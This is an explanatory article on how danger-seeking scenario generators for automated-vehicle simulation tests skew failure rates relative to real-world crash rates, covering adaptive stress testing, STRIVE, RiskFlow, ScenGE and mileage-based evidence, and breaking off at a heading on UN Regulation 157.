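# Adversarially generated test scenarios and the risk of misjudging how safe an automated vehicle is

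## Background: scenario tests and crash rates

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does the driving for some or all of a trip. Before the vehicle carries passengers, and again whenever its software changes, someone has to judge how often it will crash. Some of the evidence comes from public roads and closed tracks, but a great deal comes from simulation, where engineers can stage a near-collision thousands of times without hurting anyone. Programs now generate many of these simulated tests, and the most aggressive programs are designed to search for crashes. This helps engineers find defects, but it also makes the share of failed tests, by itself, a poor guide to the danger on the road.

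### One simulated run

The *system under test* is the automated driving system whose safety is in question. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Perception uses the data to identify lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Planning predicts where those vehicles and pedestrians will go and computes a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking. Some systems use a single neural network for everything after sensing. Testers often treat the whole system as a black box, which means they supply inputs and observe outputs without needing a model of its internals. Black-box methods scale to large, complex systems because they need no such model, according to *Failure Probability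 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

A *scenario* is a road layout, a starting state and the behaviour of the other road users over a short period, usually a few seconds. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) represents it as a sequence of the state of all the vehicles at the first instant, the actions of the surrounding vehicles, the state at the next instant, and so on up to a fixed end. A much simpler case is the cut-in, where another car changes lane into the gap ahead. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cut-in with just two numbers, the distance between the cars at the moment of the lane change and its rate of change at that moment.

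In one scenario, a car pulls in 12 metres ahead of the test vehicle while travelling 5 metres per second slower. The simulator computes what the test vehicle's sensors would pick up or, in a set-up that needs less computation, passes the positions straight to the planner. The system under test returns a steering and braking command. The simulator applies the command, moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats the cycle. This is called *closed-loop simulation* because the system's actions change what happens next. In *log replay*, the other road users repeat recorded movements and do not react to anything. If the system takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 4 metres per second squared, while the other car holds its speed, the test vehicle closes 5.6 metres of the gap before the speeds match. That leaves 6.4 metres, so the run is a pass.

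If the other car had left only 6 metres, the final gap would have been under half a metre. Li and colleagues count a crash whenever the gap falls below a set threshold, so whether this run counts as one depends on the threshold the tester chooses. Correct driving is even harder to define. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a vehicle that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, which breaks a rule but may be the right thing to do. The paper scores each run with a continuous measure of safety instead of defining "correct" driving. Its main example is the smallest *time to collision*, meaning the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and course. In the 12-metre cut-in, time to collision starts at 2.4 seconds, drops to 1.9 just before the brakes take hold, and then rises. A run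 is unsafe if the lowest value falls below a limit the tester chose beforehand.

### Two distributions and two rates

A pass or a fail describes the vehicle in one scenario. To get from there to a statement about risk, one also has to know how often the vehicle will meet that scenario. The *natural distribution*, p, is how often each scenario occurs in real traffic where the system will operate, and researchers estimate it from recordings of ordinary driving. The *crash rate* then follows as a sum over all scenarios x:

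crash rate = Σ p(x) · P(failure in x)

Li et al. and Yang et al. both start from this sum. In the simple cut-in, the second factor is either 1 or 0, but it can lie anywhere in between when sensor noise or timing varies from run to run. The sum gives the crash probability per encounter, and multiplying it by the number of encounters per mile gives the crash rate per mile. Because p depends on where and how the vehicle is used, the same vehicle with the same software can have different crash rates in Phoenix and in a city with snow.

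The *test distribution*, q, is how often each scenario occurs in the test set. Replacing p with q in the sum gives the *test failure rate*, the share of tests that the system fails. The vehicle's behaviour enters both sums in the same way, so they differ only in their weights, which can be enormously different.

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is very tight, and the system crashes in a fifth of the tight ones and none of the rest. Its crash rate is 0.00001 × 0.2, or two crashes per million cut-ins. If the vehicle meets one cut-in every five miles, that is 40 crashes per 100 million miles. Now suppose a test team builds a set in which half of the cut-ins are tight. The same vehicle fails 10% of these tests, which is 50,000 times its crash rate per cut-in.

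Tests can also understate the risk of a crash. Suppose the system handles motorcycles badly, but the team includes none in its scenarios. Then q is zero for every scenario with a motorcycle, and the test failure rate does not reflect the weakness. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests that engineers build around a surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the real vehicle. If the real vehicle has unsafe states that the surrogate lacks, the tests will rarely reach them, and the estimated crash rate may be too low.

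### How many crash-free miles

Crashes are too rare for us to estimate the crash rate simply by drawing tests from p or by driving on real roads and counting crashes.

Let r be the probability of a crash in any one mile, the same for every mile and independent from mile to mile. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than r has to drive far enough that a vehicle with rate r would get through without a crash at most 5% of the time. So (1 − r)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, which gives

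n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a rate of one crash per million miles, the vehicle needs about three million miles with no crash at all.

In their 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this formula to the 2013 rates of American human drivers. Because a real vehicle will have some failures, they also asked two harder questions: how far it must drive before anyone can estimate its rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that its rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists.

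| 95% confidence throughout | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to support a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

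A fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. The figure in the next row is in the billions because an estimate good to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. They doubted that even those would remove the uncertainty before vehicles went on sale.

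A decade later, driving on public roads has produced more evidence than that report expected. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, very nearly the figure in the first column. The zero-failure formula still does not apply to this record. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider. Whether such a death counts depends on how failure is defined, so the record is no longer clearly free of failures.

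Automated vehicles have driven enough miles to estimate the rates of more common crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. The company made this comparison itself, and the human figure is adjusted upward to account for injuries not reported to the police. An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

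Mileage is now enough to settle some questions about one company's vehicles in the cities where they already drive, once they have driven the miles. It is much less useful for assessing a new software release, a new city, or a competitor with a small fleet. The rule of three also works only if the crash rate stays constant over the whole distance, and a developer who keeps improving the software is trying to lower that rate.

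Simulation makes each mile cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. For the invented vehicle with two crashes per million cut-ins, testers who draw cut-ins from p need about 1.5 million runs without a crash to support a rate that low. To estimate the rate to within 20%, they need about 48 million runs, which would produce about 96 crashes. In almost all of those runs, a car would change lanes and nothing else would happen. The test set in which half the cut-ins are tight would produce the same 96 crashes in about 960 runs, which is why testers skew the tests. However, the share of crashes among those 960 runs describes q, and testers must reweight the results to learn anything about p.

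### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) name the general problem in their title, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are so rare, and involve so many variables (weather, road layout, the behavior of every other road user), that most driving data contain very little information about them. The two difficulties compound each other. A tester who knew that all the danger lay in tight cut-ins could test those directly, but in real traffic the dangerous combinations of variables are scattered through a space far too large to search evenly.

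The argument applies to training as well as testing. A neural network learns through many small corrections, each averaged over a batch of examples. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical, and the others contribute nothing to the correction on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the correction is then at least a million times that of an estimate that leaves out the ordinary driving, and that this factor grows tenfold each time critical events become ten times rarer. The proof assumes, roughly, that the size of a single example's correction does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng think this holds approximately, mostly at the start of training, so the exact factor is probably less reliable than the general finding that variance increases as critical events become rarer.

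Leaving out ordinary driving is also difficult, because someone has to decide what counts as ordinary. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint of the paper points out that crashes alone are not enough. Near misses are informative too, and the recording of a crash usually includes some driving from before the danger began.

These problems get worse as vehicles get safer, because a safer vehicle produces fewer critical events. Each improvement therefore leaves less data for developing the next one and checking that it worked. Kalra and Paddock had noticed the difficulty with testing in their mileage figures. Generated scenarios are one response, but Liu and Feng consider them limited so far, since many existing methods can handle only short stretches of road with a few other moving objects.

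### Finding failures and estimating risk

An engineer repairing a vehicle and an official deciding whether to allow it on the road can need different things from the same test results. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification means finding any failure at all. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the most probable failure under some model of the disturbances, which here would be the behaviour of other traffic. Failure probability estimation means working out how probable failure is, and the survey singles it out as important for acceptance and certification. The first two tasks both involve finding failures, so in practice there are two purposes, finding failures and estimating how probable failure is.

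Almost any q works for finding failures. A single reproducible crash in a fair scenario proves that a defect exists, however contrived the search that found it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. This matters little when the goal is to find failures, because an engineer can fix that one and run the search again.

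The same habit causes serious errors when estimating risk, because the crash rate is a sum over every scenario. An estimate therefore needs all the important kinds of failure, each in its right proportion. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) observes that solving the estimation problem also largely solves the tasks of finding failures and identifying the most likely one, because a map of failures with their probabilities contains both. But a list of 500 crashes isn't enough to compute a crash rate without a record of how often each situation arises in traffic.

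The two purposes are easy to confuse because both produce a number of the same form, failures divided by tests. Tang and colleagues describe the field's typical problem as generating critical scenarios that lead to failures such as collisions, so a large share of the available results comes from work done for the first purpose. The question is how far using those results for the second purpose can overstate or understate the risk, and what a tester would have to know about p, q and the scenarios to tell which.

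## How generators optimised for danger skew the test set

In the invented test set where half the cut-ins are tight, a person chose the skew and could write it down. When a program picks the scenarios, its search determines the test distribution q, and usually nobody has a formula for q.

A scenario generator that searches for danger is an optimiser. It starts from material such as a simulator, a recording or even a sentence, changes how other road users behave to raise a danger score, and keeps the results that stay within certain limits. Generators vary a good deal in how much they record about the probability of their scenarios. Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, records more than most later methods.

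### Adaptive stress testing

The method began with aircraft. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft approach each other, it passed prototypes to a validation team. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, who were part of that team, describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) how they searched the prototypes for weaknesses. They were looking for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

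The search needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings, and a probability model for everything in those surroundings that varies at random. Lee and colleagues call the random quantities *disturbances*. A gust of wind is one, and so is the way another driver steers. If sₜ is the state of the simulation at time step t and xₜ is the disturbance at that step, the model supplies p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability density of that disturbance in that state. Engineers build the model from data or from expert judgement. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

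maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Finding a failure would be too easy to be of much use if the search ignored how likely each scenario is. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the collision. Lee and colleagues use this example to explain why they look for the most likely failure and not just any failure.

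They solve the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours the actions that lead to a higher total. Here the agent is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the reward is:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the last
- R, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing

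Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an agent that collects the highest total also finds the most likely failure, provided the gap between R and −d is large enough. Suppose R is zero and the tester measures d in feet. In one run, the aircraft stay 200 feet outside the limits after fairly ordinary disturbances whose logarithms add up to −3, so the total is −203. A second and a third run both end in near mid-air collisions after stranger disturbances, with totals of −12 and −9. The third run has the highest total, even though the first is by far the most likely of the three. The third run's total is 3 higher than the second's, which means it is about 20 times as likely.

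The miss distance matters mostly at the start, when the agent has found no failures and needs a way to tell which runs are promising. Once it has found a failure, the reward does not depend on how severe the failure is, and the agent spends all its remaining effort looking for more likely failures.

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent could not observe the state or set the disturbances directly. Instead, the agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixes the next random draw, so repeating a sequence of seeds repeats the run. Their algorithm, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences and spends most of its runs on the branches with the best rewards so far, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It outputs the seed sequence of the best run, which an engineer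 can replay.

Each failure therefore comes with a probability under a stated model, which most later generators don't provide, but this isn't the probability that the system fails. For example, a vehicle might fail in two ways. The first requires one exact sequence of disturbances, with a probability of one in a million. The second can result from any of 10,000 different sequences, each with a probability of one in 100 million. The search returns the first failure because its one sequence is 100 times as likely as any single sequence of the second kind. On the road, the second kind of failure would happen 100 times as often, because the probabilities of its 10,000 sequences add up to one in 10,000.

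The search also neither uses nor provides an estimate of how often encounters begin in the simulated starting state. The simulator resets to that state before every run, so the probability of a path measures only how likely its disturbances are once an encounter has begun there.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how aviation engineers estimate failure probabilities by running simulations on an airspace encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet. They also use stress testing. Neither method necessarily covers all possible scenarios, so neither gives a guarantee. Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to automated driving and even to large language models, where a good encounter model is much harder to obtain.

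### STRIVE and the learned traffic model

Using adaptive stress testing on a city street requires specifying how probable every movement of every nearby driver is. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a generator that uses a neural network to learn these probabilities from recordings.

STRIVE takes as input a planner to attack, a map, and an eight-second recorded scene from nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic. The planner receives the exact positions of the other vehicles, so STRIVE tests its decisions but not perception. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of the scene as recorded and can change the other six.

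The traffic model is a *variational autoencoder*. During training, an encoder compresses each vehicle's movement into a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and a decoder turns the list back into accelerations and turning rates. A simple mechanical model of a vehicle then converts these into a path, which rules out physically impossible motion. Adjusting a latent vector changes a whole manoeuvre at once, and because the decoder has learned from real traffic, most vectors close to those of real drivers produce believable driving. The model also includes a prior, a probability distribution over latent vectors given the map and the first two seconds. Common manoeuvres have a higher density under the prior than odd ones.

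The search works directly on the latent vectors. At each step, the decoder turns them into paths, the planner drives through the resulting traffic, and the program adjusts the vectors to reduce a sum of four terms:

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv is the squared distance between the test vehicle and the others, weighted heavily towards whichever vehicle and moment are already closest to a collision, so nobody has to choose the adversary beforehand. L_prior penalises latent vectors that are improbable under the prior, L_init penalises departures from the recorded scene, and L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road. Because the program can't compute gradients through a black-box planner, it gives the test vehicle a latent vector as well and repeatedly refits it to match the planner's real path. For the planner that reacted to traffic, this imitation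 was off by 1.23 metres at the end of the search, on a vehicle about 4 metres long.

L_prior seems to play the same role as the log-probability in adaptive stress testing. The difference is in a weight. STRIVE multiplies the penalty on vehicle i by

γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

where δᵢₜ is the weight that L_adv gives to vehicle i at time t, and all the δ together add up to one. Suppose one car has 95% of the total because it is about to hit the test vehicle. The search multiplies its penalty for improbable driving by 0.05, while a car far down the road keeps nearly all of its penalty. The bystanders have to drive normally, and the car that causes the crash hardly has to at all. Rempe and colleagues did this on purpose. The recordings they trained on contain no collisions, and with a large penalty they found it difficult to make any vehicle collide with the planner.

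A second optimisation then holds the other vehicles to their paths and searches for a path on which the test vehicle avoids a collision. STRIVE discards the scenario if it finds no such path. It found one for 86.8% of the crashes of a rule-based planner. Rempe and colleagues sort the remaining crashes by the direction and angle of impact.

Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 scenes and used a rough filter to keep the ones most likely to yield a useful crash, which left fewer than 500. The rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the scenes that STRIVE then altered, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes in their original form. The filter, the search and the check for a solution don't account for how often a situation arises, so the final mix of scenarios mostly reflects where this planner is weak and which crashes are easy to find by search. Head-on crashes, for example, were the most common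 type, but this doesn't show that cars often meet head-on. Rempe and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that their planner can't change lanes.

### Diffusion, flow and language models

Most later generators replace the autoencoder with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded examples and can then produce new ones from pure noise. The generator can push the unfinished scenario towards danger each time it removes some noise, a technique called guidance.

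In 2025, Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene*, set the problem out in a way that looks as if it should protect realism. They choose the adversary's path to maximise risk, subject to a budget:

maximise risk(path), subject to cost(path) < c

The risk covers how near the adversary comes to the test vehicle, whether they collide, and how much of its route the test vehicle fails to complete. The cost measures how unnatural the path is. The framework allows many kinds of cost, including broken traffic rules and harsh acceleration, but the experiments use only the difference between the adversary's speed and a common driving speed. A car that crosses the centre line at an ordinary speed therefore has zero cost, although the diffusion model will still tend to pull it back towards typical driving. Even a better cost would only be checked against the budget c, so a manoeuvre that happens daily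 and one that happens once in ten years could both fall under it, and nothing would then distinguish them.

RiskFlow has no term for probability in its guidance. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, train a *flow model*, which turns noise into a finished result in a single pass where the diffusion models in their comparison need 100. The input is the current traffic, the map and about three seconds of history. The program first picks between two and ten vehicles to control, ranked by time to collision. The flow model produces 5.2 seconds of acceleration and turning for the traffic, and 30 small corrections then adjust the controlled vehicles to reduce

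50 · L_adv + 1 · L_map

L_adv is the distance from each controlled vehicle to the nearest vehicle outside the controlled group, and L_map penalises leaving the road. By default, the simulator plays the first half-second, and then the cycle repeats. The output is a complete moving traffic scene. Each scene takes an average of 49 seconds to compute, compared with 18 minutes for one of the diffusion generators tested.

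RiskFlow's collision figures may include crashes that don't involve the system under test, because L_adv pulls vehicles towards one another, whichever they are, and Li, Lan and colleagues count a scene as a collision if any two road users touch. They also give every generator a realism score, which combines driving off the road, distance from the recorded paths, and unusual acceleration and jerk. As the number of controlled vehicles rises from two to ten, STRIVE's score drops from 0.62 to 0.14 and RiskFlow's from 0.92 to 0.58. A scenario can do well on all of these measures and still almost never happen.

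A language model can also add the danger to a scenario. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenGE, a generator that starts from a one-sentence description of harmless traffic. ScenGE looks up relevant entries in a collection of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation from a US government report. It passes them to a language model and instructs it to add one road user who breaks the rules in a plausible way, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. A template turns the answer into code that runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

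The second stage adds ten background vehicles and changes the paths of the four that matter most to the encounter. Its objective rewards these four for moving close to the test vehicle and blocking that vehicle's view of the adversary, and penalises jerky motion. So the constraints on ScenGE are the source material, the template and this smoothness penalty. The pre-crash types come from real crashes, but the objective has no term for how often each type, or each version of it, occurs. Liu and colleagues chose to spread the resulting 800 scenarios evenly over eight kinds of traffic situation.

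They ran the same three driving agents on scenarios from ScenGE and from five other generators, with the same eight situations and the same routes. The average collision rates were:

| Generator | Collision rate of the same three agents |
|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 49.3% |
| ChatScene | 75.1% |
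| ScenGE | 82.0% |

Liu and colleagues present this as a success for ScenGE, and it is a success at finding failures. But the agents were the same in every row, so the whole difference between 40% and 82% comes from the generators. Quoting either figure as a fact about the agents would be misleading, because it mainly reflects which generator was used.

### Why a penalty for unusual driving does not restore the frequencies

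A stronger realism penalty may not fix this. Even if the generator were penalised for every improbable scenario, those that remained would not necessarily be about as common as real dangerous situations.

Adding a likelihood term to the search doesn't make a generator produce crashes in proportion to their real-world frequency, partly because the search returns peaks of its objective. Suppose a generator maximises danger(x) + λ · log p(x), where p is a perfect model of how likely each scenario is and λ is a sensible weight. There are two kinds of crash to find, one from sudden braking that occurs once in 1,000 encounters and one from wrong-way driving that occurs once in a million. If the generator starts from 500 scenes and climbs to the nearest peak each time, the number of wrong-way crashes it returns depends on how many of those scenes lie on the slope below that peak. Nothing ensures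 that it returns one for every 1,000 braking crashes. A larger λ moves the peaks towards more common driving and may remove some of them, but it doesn't turn the count into a frequency. People also set λ by eye, as Rempe and colleagues did when they balanced STRIVE's terms by looking at a small set of generated scenarios.

The skew is much easier to measure when a generator samples scenarios at random from a known probability distribution, because a tester can then work out how far each scenario is over-represented. A tester can't do this for a hill-climbing search that stops at a local maximum, because the search doesn't sample from a known distribution.

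The learned p is also least reliable for crashes. STRIVE's traffic model had no collisions in its training data, so its density for a car driving into another one is extrapolated from safe driving. Two models could fit the recordings equally well and still differ a thousandfold on that density. A smaller technical problem is that STRIVE's prior gives a density for latent vectors. Many vectors can decode to nearly the same path, so the density of one vector isn't the probability of the path.

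RiskFlow's own tests suggest that a traffic model's estimates of what is likely on the road can be badly wrong. Li, Lan and colleagues ran their flow model without any guidance towards danger, and 44% to 51% of the scenes still contained a collision, depending on how many vehicles the program controlled. According to Rempe and colleagues, the nuScenes recordings contain none. With full guidance, the collision rate was 39% to 46%, and it was lower than the unguided rate in all five settings. The cause isn't clear, but it may be small errors that build up as the simulation runs. If a traffic model produces collisions in about half of its scenes without guidance, a scenario's closeness to that model is a very poor measure of how rare the scenario is on the road, and most of the collisions in the guided runs may come more from the model's mistakes than from the adversarial search.

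Like adaptive stress testing, a traffic model doesn't account for how likely the starting scene is. It estimates what happens in the next few seconds given the road and the last few seconds, but not how often a vehicle will be on that road with that traffic around it. In STRIVE, a filter also removes more than half of the recorded scenes before the penalty is applied.

*RCG* (2025) grounds the search in real crashes, altering real driving data with the help of a general representation of how real crashes unfold. This may well produce more believable crashes. But crash records alone can't be used to recover p, because they describe the mix of situations only among encounters that ended badly, mostly with a human at the wheel, and leave out the encounters that ended well.

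### Two systems on the same test set

The loss of frequencies can do more than inflate a number. Suppose encounters come in three kinds, and two driving systems, A and B, fail in them with these probabilities:

| Encounter | Share of real traffic | Share of test set | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 0.0999% | 20% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Extreme | 0.0001% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

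The crash rates follow from the shares of real traffic:

A: 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.000999 × 0.001 + 0.000001 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 per million encounters

B: 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.000999 × 0.001 + 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 11.1 per million encounters

The test failure rates follow from the shares of the test set:

A: 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 40%

B: 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 8%

Both results are far too high to be read as crash rates. They overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 160,000 for A and about 7,200 for B, so no single correction factor would fix both. They also put A and B in the wrong order, because A fails five times as many tests as B but crashes less than a quarter as often.

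The reason is that about 90% of B's crashes come from ordinary encounters, which the test set doesn't cover. B drives carelessly in these very slightly more often than A, but they are so common that this difference determines which one crashes more overall. Extreme encounters account for a fifth of A's crashes and about 1% of B's.

Suppose each developer makes one improvement. A's developer reduces the failure probability in extreme scenarios from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers the test failure rate from 40% to 8% and the crash rate from 2.5 to 2.1 per million encounters. B's developer reduces the small failure probability in ordinary driving to 0.000001, which lowers the crash rate from 11.1 to 2.1 per million. The two systems are now identical. B's improvement prevents 9 crashes per million encounters, compared with 0.4 for A's, but it leaves the test failure rate unchanged.

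Adding some ordinary traffic to the test set wouldn't necessarily solve this. B's failure rate is 0.000009 higher than A's in ordinary encounters, while A's is 0.4 higher than B's in extreme ones. The set therefore needs more than about 44,000 ordinary encounters for every extreme one before it correctly shows B to be worse. Real traffic has about a million. A set with one extreme scenario in 10,000 would look ordinary to anyone browsing it, but its expected failure rates would still rank B as safer than A. Reweighting the original results could correct the balance between hard and extreme encounters, but it can't make up for the ordinary encounters that the set leaves out.

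A search designed for comparisons has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues extended their method to differential adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators side by side and looks for the most likely path on which one system fails and a baseline does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. This is a good way to find out whether a new version has introduced a fault. But A and B each sometimes fail where the other does not, so the search could find a failure whichever system is the baseline, and one failure from each would not show that B crashes more than four times as often as A.

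### Do adversarial scores predict ordinary driving?

The example shows that a reversal is possible, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether it happens with real systems. The obvious experiment would score several driving systems on adversarial scenarios and on a large sample of ordinary traffic, then check whether the two rankings agree. Papers on generators rarely report such a comparison. They usually show that their scenarios cause more crashes than those from other generators, and that training on them reduces those crashes.

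A side experiment by Rempe and colleagues comes closest to a direct result. They tuned the settings of their rule-based planner in several ways and measured each version on regular scenes and STRIVE's crash scenes, none of which they had used for tuning.

| Version of the planner | Crashes in regular scenes | Crashes in STRIVE scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on regular scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Tuned on regular and STRIVE scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
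| Separate settings for danger, with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% |

The first two rows show the same kind of reversal as the example. The second version is clearly the better planner by the adversarial score, but it is the worse one in regular scenes. It would be better overall only if STRIVE-like scenes made up more than about 7.5% of all driving (the point where 1.4 extra crashes per 100 regular scenes balance 17.2 fewer per 100 STRIVE scenes). In the third row, the planner had a separate group of settings for dangerous moments, and it improved on the adversarial scenes without getting worse in the regular ones, so improving one score doesn't have to worsen the other.

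This result comes from one simple planner that can't change lanes, and a difference of 1.4 percentage points is weak evidence. The regular scenes aren't a representative sample of traffic either. Even with the best settings chosen separately for every scene, the planner would have crashed in 3.2% of them, a rate no one would accept in a vehicle on the road. Still, the result shows that the same change can improve a planner's adversarial score and make its ordinary driving worse.

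More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues report that agents they trained on ScenGE's scenarios made safer decisions on recorded nuScenes data. This suggests that agents can learn something of general value from adversarial scenarios. It doesn't establish whether the agent with the best adversarial score is also the best in ordinary traffic, which a buyer or regulator would want to know.

Another approach is to check whether generated crashes resemble real ones. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025), in *Synthetic versus real*, compared two collections. The synthetic one was DeepScenario, for which an optimiser had searched for situations dangerous to Apollo, an automated driving system, on a simulated map of San Francisco. It holds 33,530 scenarios, including 1,050 collisions. The real one consisted of the reports companies file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles when their automated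 vehicles are in a collision during test drives.

Only five attributes appeared in both collections: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. Song and colleagues first compared how common each value of these attributes was in each collection and found significant differences. They then treated each collision as a point in a space of attributes and measured how far the synthetic points lay from the real ones. The two collections were similar by that measure.

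These findings are compatible. Suppose 5% of real collisions happen at night in the rain, but 60% of those an optimiser produces do. Every synthetic collision could closely match a real one, even though collisions in these conditions would be overrepresented by a factor of twelve. We would expect this pattern if a generator produced realistic kinds of crashes but not at realistic frequencies. The study isn't enough to establish that this is the explanation. Song and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that the datasets are too small and the attributes too few. The five attributes mostly describe the weather and the road, and leave out nearly everything the drivers did.

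There is more evidence on a related question, whether scenarios that end in a crash in simulation also do so in the physical world. Tang and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation led to real collisions, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation stayed safe. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) uses a small-scale vehicle and its digital twin to compare pure simulation, two kinds of mixed test and full physical tests. Such experiments check whether P(failure in x) is right for a given scenario x. That matters a great deal, but even if every simulated crash also happened on the test track, we still wouldn't know how often each scenario occurs on the road.

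*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes a more direct measure of agreement, called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which is meant to certify that synthetic test outcomes match real-world ones. It also finds that neither scenario tests nor counting miles is better in every case. To settle whether adversarial scores predict safety in ordinary driving, researchers would need several systems with known crash rates on the road, and few fleets have driven far enough to establish a rate.

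## Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A search rewarded for causing collisions will sometimes find ones that no driver could have prevented. If a parked car pulls out two metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, for example, the vehicle will crash whoever is driving. Engineers learn nothing about the system under test from such a crash. Counting it as a failure raises the test failure rate, which is already distorted because the tests overrepresent rare scenarios.

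To separate these crashes from real failures, testers can put a different driver in the same scenario. The *reference driver* is a model of a careful and competent driver, and an *avoidable crash* is one that happens to the system under test but would not have happened to the reference driver. For a scenario x:

avoidable(x) = 1 if the system crashes in x and the reference driver does not, and 0 otherwise

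In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to the collisions from four generators, including their own, CARS. For the other three, most collisions were unavoidable. The significance of this result depends on the reference driver.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

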